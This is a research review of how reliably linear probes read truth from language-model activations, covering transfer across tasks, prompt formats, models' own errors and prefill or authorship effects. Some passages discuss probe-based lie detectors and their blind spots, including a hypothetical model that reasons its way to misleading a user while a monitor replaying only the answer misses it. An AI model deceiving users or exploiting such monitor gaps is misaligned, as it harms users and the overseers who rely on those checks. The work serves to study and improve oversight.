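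A probe can fail on a harder version of the task it was trained on. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on similar sentences with only two cities had an AUROC of 0.57, close to chance, while a probe trained on five-city sentences reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information about whether the count was right, but the two-city probe didn't detect it.

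### Does low similarity rule out a shared direction?

Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several irreconcilable geometries of truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from finding no cosine similarity above 0.31 between directions fitted to three sets of questions in five models. But these numbers are hard to interpret, because two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activations that Azizian and colleagues used would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A value of 0.3 or 0.4 could therefore reflect a good deal of shared structure.

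Cosine similarity can also be low for two probes that behave identically. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and the second is always 0. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but their scores match on every sentence because their weights differ only for the second number. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and vary mainly along a small fraction of them, so much of the difference between two probes may have no effect on their scores.

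Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a measure that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. In the example above, this similarity is 1. Ying and colleagues predict how well a probe will do on a new task by measuring its similarity to a probe trained on that task. On truthfulness datasets in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 44% for ordinary cosine similarity.

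Their explanation is that both quantities depend on how well the first probe separates the new data. Let $s$ be the gap between its average scores for true and false examples, divided by the typical spread within each group. If the scores follow a bell curve and the two groups are equally large, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\big(s/\sqrt2\big),\qquad \cos_\Sigma\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second formula assumes that the new task's own probe separates its data very well. With $s=1$, the AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity 0.45. With $s=2$, they are 0.92 and 0.71. The measure needs labelled examples from the new task, so it can explain a failure but not predict one in a setting without labels. It also works less well for difference-of-means probes.

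A shared direction may exist even when probes transfer poorly, because a probe trained on one task may mix a general signal with features specific to that task. When *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained a single probe on all its domains, the probe did well on every one, including pairs of domains where a probe trained on one had failed on the other. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than seven separate probes.

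But a joint probe that works doesn't prove that the model has a common representation of truth. Suppose a model's activations consisted of two numbers, and true and false sentences differed only in the first number for one task and only in the second for another. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be useless on each other's tasks, yet their sum, (1, 1), could work on both. Azizian and colleagues' joint probe performed about as well as the sum of their separate probes, as we would expect if this were happening. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also raises the possibility that its general directions are combinations of specific ones. In its experiments, pushing a model's activations along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, whereas pushing them along most specific directions increased it.

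The evidence therefore leaves open whether models have one truth direction. It shows more clearly that training a probe on one kind of task gives little assurance that it will work on another.

### What comes before the sentence

The activation at the end of a sentence also depends on the text before it, and sometimes it should. For example, learning that New York is in the northern hemisphere is a good reason to doubt that its shortest day is in June. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond correctly to such information. They put one or more premises before a hypothesis and gave each premise a verdict, as in 'The statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere." is correct'. They then measured the probability the probe assigned to the hypothesis.

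The table shows average probabilities for logistic regression probes on school science questions, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Premise before the hypothesis | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Supporting, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicting, called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
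| Contradicting, called correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Even the probe trained without premises moved in the right direction when the premise was called correct. The rows with "incorrect" are harder to explain. If the model accepted the verdict, denying a supporting premise should not make the hypothesis more probable. If it ignored the verdict and relied on its own view of the premise, the first two rows should be equal. The probabilities fall between these two predictions.

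Irrelevant text also had a large effect on the probe's scores. When the probe was trained without premises, replacing the premise with random characters shifted the hypothesis's score about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise shifted it about 0.9 times as much. These ratios fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 when Schouten and colleagues included premises in the training data. Random characters are no evidence for or against a hypothesis, so a score that responds to them this strongly can't be measuring only belief.

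Schouten and colleagues also changed activations in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, moving premises that the prompt called correct toward the "false" end of the truth direction. The probability of hypotheses that the premise supported fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the probability of those it contradicted rose. This suggests that the model uses the premise's position along the direction when it processes what follows. However, they measured these probabilities with the same direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

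A longer context can reverse a probe's ranking of true and false answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations that the model had not written, including one about chakras. By the end, a factuality probe scored false answers about the topic above true ones, though it still ranked basic science facts correctly.

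### Chat templates and the choice of token

A chat template is the set of markers that show where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. Markers before a sentence change the probe's input by altering the activations within the sentence, just as a premise does. When markers follow the sentence, its full stop is no longer the last token of the prompt, so the researcher has to choose which of the two tokens to probe.

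In the simplest case, the template adds the same vector $c$ to every activation. The score then becomes

$$w\cdot(h+c)+b=(w\cdot h+b)+w\cdot c.$$

If a template adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, every score from a linear probe with weights $w$ shifts by $w\cdot c$, so the ranking stays the same but the old threshold no longer fits. The probe that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on plain text behaved roughly this way, although in Llama it preserved the ranking only in later layers. If the template instead changes the direction in which true and false sentences differ, the ranking can fail too, and a new threshold won't fix it.

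Subtracting the average activation in each format can correct a constant shift without labels, but only if the proportion of true sentences is about the same across formats. Suppose true sentences score 1, false ones score −1, and 95% of the sentences in the new format are true. The average score is 0.9, so after subtraction the true sentences score only 0.1, barely above a threshold of zero. A monitor would face this problem if lies were rare.

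Poulis and colleagues compared bare sentences with the same sentences placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". At some layers, probes trained on the bare sentences did much worse on the second format, even for simple facts about cities. The question itself seems to have caused the drop, rather than the change in the last token from a full stop to a colon, because ending the prompt with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions appear. However, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts about cities when both came with a question about correctness.

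Where the probe reads the activation matters most when other text follows the claim. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned about 5,200 true and false statements into short scripted conversations and always took the activation at the last token. Probes trained on the bare statements worked quite well when the conversation ended with the claim, but very poorly when small talk came after it. A fixed closing phrase that asked the model to consider truth and lies in the conversation helped a lot, if the training conversations had it too. A closing phrase about counting letters helped less but was still better than no phrase, so part of the benefit came from ending every prompt the same way.

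There may be no single best token at which to apply a probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* moved a statement probe from the end of the sentence to the marker that closes the turn. The probe's score rose from 0.63 to 0.90 on a test with personas that assert falsehoods, but it did worse on two of three tests designed to expose misleading cues.

### Separating format from authorship

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on bare sentences and 0.70 on a model's own answers in a chat. Before concluding that the model represents its own claims differently, a researcher should test the probe on sentences of known truth value placed in the model's turn, with the same template, a similar preceding conversation and the same choice of token. If the AUROC is about 0.70 there too, the format is enough to explain the drop, which is then not evidence that authorship matters. If it is 0.97, the format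 probably didn't cause the drop, but the cause could still be that the model's answers are harder or cover different subjects.

When the probe fails on these formatted sentences, training a second probe in the new format can help show why. If the second probe succeeds, the information is still in the activations and the first probe used the wrong direction. If it also fails, the information may be at another token or layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Either way, a low score from the first probe on one of the model's own answers in that format would be poor evidence that the model disbelieved what it wrote.

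## Can it tell when the model's own answer is wrong?

A model that makes an honest mistake may be guessing, or it may have learned something false. A probe may catch a guess, because the activations may reflect the model's uncertainty. But a probe that detects what the model believes should miss a falsehood the model has learned, so how well it detects honest mistakes depends a lot on which mistakes the test contains.

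A model can also write a sentence and then represent it as false in its activations. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggest three ways this could happen. First, a model can't take back a token once it has written it. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. The GPT-4 of March 2023 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Second, a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will sometimes pick a bad one. Third, if a sentence has many correct endings, they split the probability, so a single wrong ending can be the most likely one.

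### A first test on 245 sentences

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the activations for 6,084 true and false sentences. They generated most of these from templates and made the false ones by swapping in a random wrong value, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". On topics the classifier had not seen, its accuracy at the best layer averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b, a 2022 model from Meta, and 83% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

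To test the classifier on a model's own claims, Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT a true sentence and let it write the next one. They dropped sentences that made no factual claim, and three people checked the remaining 245. The classifier, trained only on given sentences, labelled 64% of OPT's sentences correctly at the best layer, with an AUROC of 0.76. It called about 70% of them true, but only 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the other sentences rose to 71%.

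That matches the average for OPT on unfamiliar topics in the given sentences, so there was no obvious loss once the threshold was corrected. But the final test had only about 170 sentences, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points. Some labels were also debatable. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although Azaria and Mitchell say that it is true in winter. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because OPT was a weak model even in 2023. When prompted with examples to label its own sentences, OPT did no better than chance.

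### Two studies that seem to disagree

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated this work on the same two models and got almost the same results on the given sentences, including 83% for Llama 2. They then built a larger test from the models' own answers to quiz questions from TriviaQA. Each model answered every question ten times in a full sentence, and GPT-4o mini compared the answers with the reference answer. Servedio and colleagues kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time.

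The classifier did little better than guessing on these answers, even though it had been trained on the same model's answers to questions from other quiz websites. Its average accuracy was between 56% and 59% for Llama 2, depending on the layer, and between 56% and 58% for OPT. Adjusting the threshold made no real difference.

An appendix reports direct transfer, with the classifier trained on Azaria and Mitchell's given sentences instead. Its accuracy was about 54% to 58% on OPT's answers, and most Llama 2 results were similarly poor. Training on given text therefore did almost as well as training on the model's own answers. The main problem seems to be that neither classifier had anything to detect, rather than that transfer failed, at least at the last token, where Servedio and colleagues took their activations.

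They also tested whether the original false sentences were too implausible. They replaced the random wrong values with ones that were plausible to the model, so that tantalum got the symbol "Tm" instead of "Cs". On this harder set, the classifier trained on the original sentences was 74% accurate for Llama 2, so plausible falsehoods explain only part of the fall from 83% to below 60%. The classifier also scored the model's own answers inconsistently. It gave 0.79 to Llama 2's claim that Roquefort is made from sheep's milk and 0.85 to its claim that the cheese is made from cow's milk.

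Bao and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in the same year. They trained a linear probe on simple statements and used it to filter answers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had given to TriviaQA questions, 20 for each question. Of all the answers, 55.29% were right. The probe accepted 80.26% of them, and 64.06% of the accepted answers were right. The rest follows from these three figures. For every 10,000 answers, the filter does this:

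| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 5,141 | 388 | 5,529 |
| Wrong answers | 2,885 | 1,586 | 4,471 |
| Total | 8,026 | 1,974 | 10,000 |

The filter keeps about 93% of the right answers but rejects only about 35% of the wrong ones. Four out of five rejected answers are wrong. As in Azaria and Mitchell's test, the probe labels too many sentences as true, and a stricter threshold would reject more wrong answers but also more right ones.

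If half of the answers had been right, as in Servedio and colleagues' test, these rates would give an accuracy of about 64%, the average of 93% and 35%. Servedio and colleagues' best average was 59%. The two results are only about five percentage points apart, although one study concludes that such probes are inadequate and the other that they can filter out false answers.

The choice of questions could easily explain a gap of that size. Servedio and colleagues wanted questions on which the model had some knowledge but still made mistakes, so they kept only those it answered correctly half the time. This removed questions on which the model had firm beliefs, whether true or false. It also stopped a probe from using a shortcut, which is to detect whether the question is easy instead of evaluating the answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right on easy questions and 10% on hard ones,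 with equal numbers of each. A probe that detected only difficulty would classify 90% of the answers correctly. If the model was right half the time on every question, the same probe would score 50%. Bao and colleagues' data allow this shortcut, so some of their probe's success may come from it.

The models differ too. Bao and colleagues measured the distance between the activations of true and false statements relative to the variation within each group. In Llama 3.1, this ratio peaked in the same region for every topic. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Servedio and colleagues used, it had a clear peak only for Spanish translations. Probes trained on Llama 2's activations for affirmative statements also failed on the negated versions in all six topics that Bao and colleagues tested. Llama 2 may not have had a general truth direction for a probe to find. Running both probes on the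 same model and questions would show how much of the gap comes from the model.

### Reading the answer itself

Both studies took the activation at the last token, which may not be the best place. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely and trained linear probes at different points in the response. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only the tokens of "Hartford" determine whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues call these the exact answer tokens and used another language model to find them. (A detector of invented names can skip this step by scoring every token.) The table shows the AUROC of their probes for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

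| Where the probe reads | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Probing at the exact answer works best in every column, though for Llama 3 on trivia it adds only 0.02. A low score at the end of a long response may therefore be due more to where the probe was applied than to the model.

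In the top row, the model has not written anything yet, so the probe can only be predicting whether the model will get the question right. For Mistral on trivia, this prediction is more accurate than a reading taken after the whole response. Probes on real models can therefore use the shortcut from the example of easy and hard questions, so a good AUROC on a model's own answers doesn't prove that the probe is evaluating those answers.

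To rule this out, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one the probe scored highest. Knowing how hard a question is doesn't help choose among its answers, because the difficulty is the same for all 30. Picking answers this way still made the model more accurate. The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, including questions where a right and a wrong answer came up about equally often and questions the model usually got wrong.

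These questions are much like those Servedio and colleagues kept, so that team's near-chance results don't hold for such questions in general. The difference probably comes from the better models, the better reading position, or both. However, Orgad and colleagues trained their probes on the model's own answers to the same kind of task, so their result shows that the activations contain information about whether an answer is right, but not that a probe trained on given statements would find it.

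### Planted errors and real ones

The errors in given sentences have usually been planted. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a probe trained on planted errors can detect a model's own. The errors were hallucinations, defined as content that the prompt doesn't support, even if it is true. A summary that adds a correct fact missing from the article therefore counts as a hallucination, so the experiment tests faithfulness to a source, not truth.

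CH-Wang and colleagues had a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarise news articles, reply in conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from lists of features. Annotators marked the unsupported passages in its output. For comparison, the researchers also assembled examples with planted errors. For the news task, people had edited the summaries to introduce mistakes. For the other two tasks, the researchers changed the source information so that an existing text no longer matched it.

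They report F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged responses that really contain an error) with recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

All the scores in this table are for detecting the model's own errors.

| Training data | News summaries | Conversation replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own errors | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Planted errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
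| None (random flagging at the best rate) | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Random flagging scores well on the last two tasks because errors are common there (70% of the replies contained at least one). A probe trained on planted errors did no better than random flagging on restaurant descriptions and only slightly better on replies. The training helped more with news summaries, even though the set of planted errors was smaller than the set of real ones.

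The same kind of probe detected other planted errors well, with F1 scores of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.99. High scores on planted errors are thus a poor guide to how well a probe will detect real ones. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found something similar in chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected corrupted context almost perfectly, but this did not predict whether the model's final answer would be right. One possible reason is that a model can recover from a corrupted step or make a new mistake after a sound one.

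### Guesses and firm mistakes

If a probe reads something like belief, it should catch guesses more easily than mistakes the model makes every time. Orgad and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They sorted trivia questions by how the model's 30 answers to each were distributed, then trained probes to recognise each type of question from a single response. Questions that had produced more than ten different answers were easy to recognise, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. Questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time were much harder, at 0.59 to 0.67.

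Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for the cause. In their example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". This is wrong, but Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training data, and the same association gives the right answer to where Obama studied. By contrast, a model that says the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland is probably making it up.

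To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much its predictions for the next word changed. An error counted as associated with the subject if the predictions changed more than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Out of 12,293 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 3,506 right and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

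Existing detection methods separated the unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the associated errors with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true. Similarly, when they trained the model to decline to answer, it learned to refuse on 82% of the prompts that had led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

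This matters more for questions about popular subjects. Almost every error was unassociated for the least popular subjects, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, but about 29% of errors were associated for the most popular. A detector tested mostly on obscure people will therefore look better than it would on questions about famous ones.

Some of the difficulty follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups, since their rule selects errors that the model computes in much the same way as right answers. But they also found this similarity in places that the rule doesn't use, such as the activations for the subject's name. A strong association isn't necessarily a settled belief, since a model that completes the sentence about Obama with "Chicago" might still answer "Honolulu" to a differently worded question. To show that a probe misses an error because the model believes it,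 a researcher would have to check that the model repeats the error across different wordings and relies on it elsewhere.

A probe can sometimes detect errors that a model makes consistently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests models on questions about financial reports and separately analyzes answers that a model gave all eight times it was asked. Among these, a linear probe distinguished right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single measure based on the model's output. The probe's advantage was largest for calculation errors, where the model took the right figures from the report but applied the wrong operation.

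This doesn't show that the model disbelieved those answers. A probe that read the activations before the model began to answer had most of the same advantage, and taking the answer into account added at most 0.04 to the AUROC. The probe seems mainly to have recognised the kinds of questions the model tends to get wrong, which can still help reviewers. If they could check only 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, the probe's ranking would lead them to 45% of its errors, compared with 38% for a trained combination of output measures. But the advantage disappeared on a different set of financial questions, where the probe's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.16 lower.

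### Is a probe better than the model's own probabilities?

The model's own probabilities provide a measure of confidence that needs no probe and no labelled data: multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, compared this with more than 2,000 probes trained on models' own answers. They ranked the answers by how uncertain each method was about them, then discarded the most uncertain ones first and tracked how good the remaining answers were. The score is

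$$\frac{A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $A$ is the area under the curve that plots the quality of the remaining answers as more are discarded. A perfect ranking scores 1, and discarding answers at random scores 0. The table shows the results on short answers for an updated version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which reads a middle layer and averages over the tokens of the answer.

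| Training data for the classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Many other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| No classifier, only the probability of the answer | 0.57 | 0.64 |

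The classifier was more useful than the answer's probability only for Llama, and only when the classifier was trained on data from the same dataset as the test. As in Azizian and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on a model's own answers still transferred poorly to new tasks, although probes trained separately on each dataset could do well. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues had also found that a probe applied to a new dataset rarely did better than the lowest token probability in the exact answer.

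The product of the token probabilities gets smaller with every token, so it penalises long answers and rare words even when they are accurate. On tasks with longer answers, it was no better than discarding answers at random. On those tasks, a classifier trained on the same dataset scored 0.32 for both models, but one trained on any other data scored at most 0.12.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

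*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that when a probe gives a low score to an answer the model was confident about, the best explanation is usually not that the model knew the answer was wrong. For labelled questions with candidate answers, the paper compared the model's own probability for each answer with a linear probe's estimate of whether that answer was correct. One example asks whether the musician Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probe gives "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct.

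Liu and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a probe can be right when the model's answer is wrong:

- *Confabulation*: the model is confident in a wrong answer, while the probe is unsure.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe and the model's answers are each more reliable on different questions.
- *"Deception"*: the model is confident in the wrong answer, and the probe is equally confident in the right one. Liu and colleagues use the word because earlier papers did, and don't mean that the model intends to mislead anyone.

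Only the last of these looks like a model giving an answer that it represents as false. It was rare on two of the three datasets. It was more common on the third, a set of true and false claims called CREAK, but so were cases where the probe was confidently wrong. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers assigned a 70% chance of being right were right about 70% of the time. The models' own probabilities were often too extreme.

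Heterogeneity predicts that combining the two methods should help, because each would make up for some of the other's mistakes. Liu and colleagues tried a weighted average,

$$p_{\text{combined}}=\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}},$$

and chose $\lambda$ using 500 labelled examples from each dataset. For GPT-J, a model from 2021, accuracy on science questions was 84.1% from the model's probabilities, 88.6% from the probe and 90.5% from the combination. The average beat the probe in four of the six pairings of model and dataset.

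The probe also had an unfair advantage because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the model was given none. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model, GPT-2 XL, on the same kind of examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets. So some of what looked like the model's hidden knowledge may have been the result of training the probe on the task.

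GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are far weaker than today's models, and disagreements may have different causes in more capable ones. Orgad and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that a model can contain information it fails to use, because the probe often picked the right answer from 30 samples although the model had no preference for it. But the model was divided between several answers, which isn't the same as believing one and asserting another.

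## Does it matter that the model wrote the text itself?

A probe's score can't depend directly on who wrote a sentence. Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the tokens of a text and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activation at token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The starting vector $h_i^{(0)}$ depends only on which token $x_i$ is and where it stands. Each layer then combines a token's vector with those of the tokens before it:

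$$h_i^{(\ell)}=F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

The function $F_\ell$ is the same whether the model is reading or writing. After the first layer, the activation at token $i$ depends only on the tokens up to $i$. The second layer has nothing else to work with, and neither do the layers above it, so

$$h_i^{(\ell)}=G_\ell(x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

for some fixed function $G_\ell$. A token that the model has just written goes through the same layers as one from outside, which is why replaying a text gives the same activations. The small rounding differences arise because computers may add the numbers in a different order when they process a whole text at once.

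Authorship can still affect a probe indirectly, by influencing which texts are available to score, what context comes before them, and whether a text fits what the model had already prepared to generate.

A model rarely writes a sentence like "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" without a reason, such as an instruction to mislead, so its false sentences are a different sample from those researchers write. Its word choice can also carry a lot of hidden information. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, added one of two random vectors to a Llama model's activations while it wrote, then fed the text to an unaltered copy of the model. A small neural network reading the copy's activations identified the vector for about 99% of the texts, even though only the words could have carried that information.

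Chat systems often remove a model's reasoning after it answers, which can change the activations a probe reads if the text is replayed later. Suppose a model reasons that the capital of Australia is Canberra, decides to mislead the user and answers "Sydney". A probe that runs while the model writes the answer reads activations that depend on this reasoning. If a monitor later replays only the question and the answer, the activations at "Sydney" may contain no information about the decision to mislead.

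### What the model had prepared to say

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied how well a text fits the model's plans, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B. They used both the base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model, trained further to act as an assistant. They wrote eight pairs of questions, in which one question leaves the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other fixes it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). Across 50 answers to each open question, the chat model concentrated on far fewer topics than the base model. The chat model seems to settle on a topic before writing its first word.

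G. and Lindsey then took a few opening words from the chat model's own answer to the specific question, such as "Haggis is", and prefilled them after either question. They measured how uncertain the model was about each following token by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. In all eight domains, the chat model's entropy was higher when the opening followed the open question. The model had written the same words in both cases, so the difference must come from how they fit the question before them. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed down what it might write about.

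The next experiment tested whether the model can report such a mismatch. G. and Lindsey told the chat model that there was a 50% chance that they had written the beginning of its answer. It had to answer the question and then say whether they had. A transformer stores numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to look back at that token when processing later ones. While the model was responding, G. and Lindsey replaced the keys and values stored for an open question with those from the matching specific question.

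| Question in the prompt | Answer | Stored question after overwriting | Usual verdict | Verdict after overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a food | The model's own, for example about pizza | Describe haggis | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Think of a food | Begins with the inserted words "Haggis is" | Describe haggis | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

They could make the model report a prefill that wasn't there in all eight domains, though the best moment for overwriting varied. They tested the opposite error, missing a real prefill, in the five domains where the model reliably noticed short prefills. Overwriting lowered the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four of these domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

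Overwriting worked even after the model had finished its answer, when the activations within the answer could no longer change. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with its earlier plan only when it has to judge the answer. A probe that reads the last token of the answer might not detect this comparison, even in a model that would correctly report that the answer was prefilled if asked.

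G. and Lindsey interpret the stored numbers as the model's intention, but those numbers also encode the question. After the overwriting, an answer about pizza no longer fits the stored question, which is now about haggis. The model could detect this mismatch without having stored an intention. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on a comparison with the stored question, but it doesn't separate the effect of an intention from the effect of the question.

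### "Did you mean to say that?"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and reply with the word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

Lindsey repeated the test after adding a vector for "bread" to the activations at the tokens of the original sentence. The vector came from the model's activations when it was about to talk about bread. With the vector added, the model more often said that it had intended the word, and it sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. A vector for an unrelated word did not have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector later, during the follow-up question. The model must therefore have used its state from before the prefill.

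This is better evidence for a stored intention, because adding one concept leaves the rest of the question in place. But the added vector might only make "bread" seem relevant to the sentence, and therefore a reasonable reply. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable and depend heavily on context. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly among the Claude models tested. Lindsey tested base models only on a related task, noticing a concept injected into their activations. None detected real injections more often than it raised false alarms.

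Newer models can sometimes spot longer prefills too. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this using harmless preferences, such as whether a model favours indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejects, then asked the model whether it had written that text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing its own text. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

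Models also returned to their usual preference without reporting an insertion. Their return depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed that preference, while reports of an insertion depended more on the text's style. When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue a conversation, almost none mentioned that someone had replaced an earlier reply. So a researcher can't assume that a model has accepted a prefill as its own just because it continues normally.

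This is a problem for FAR.AI's idea of prefilling "yes" after asking a model whether it has been candid. If the model was about to output "no", the probe might respond to the mismatch between that answer and the inserted "yes" rather than to a lie. A useful control would prefill unexpected answers to harmless questions, which creates a mismatch without dishonesty.

### Recognising its own writing

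A model could also recognise its own text by style, without remembering any intention to write it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed a small Llama chat model one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. The other texts were written by people, and guessing would be right half the time.

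| Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and extracts from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of texts from several sources | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than guessing on every type except the Wikipedia texts, where its small advantage could be due to chance. The base model did no better than guessing on any type.

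In a separate test, the chat model had to identify which of two texts it had written. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut the texts to equal length, the model lost most of its ability to distinguish its writing from that of other AI models, but it could still usually distinguish its writing from people's. Much of what looks like self-recognition may therefore be recognition of how chat models write.

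Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the activations that affects these judgments. They computed it by averaging the difference between activations for texts the model had correctly claimed as its own and texts it had correctly attributed to someone else. Adding this vector at the most effective layers made the model claim every text, and subtracting it made the model deny every text. Removing the component along this direction lowered the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%.

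The texts that most strongly activated the vector were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technical. The base model's activations along this direction were also higher for text that it had written, but they did not predict its answers. Training as an assistant thus seems to teach the model to use existing information about style to judge authorship.

A trained classifier can extract much more of this information than appears in the model's reports. Ardoin and colleagues used a linear classifier on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to separate its short news summaries from ones written by people. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99, even without the original article. But it had mainly learned to tell machine writing from human writing. The same classifier was 98.7% accurate at separating human summaries from those of Ministral,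 a model from another company, compared with 98.0% for Llama's own.

If people wrote the true sentences in a truth probe's training set and a model wrote the false ones, the probe could score almost perfectly by detecting authorship. It would then give low scores to everything a model writes, including true statements. To avoid this, the training set needs both true and false sentences from people and from models.

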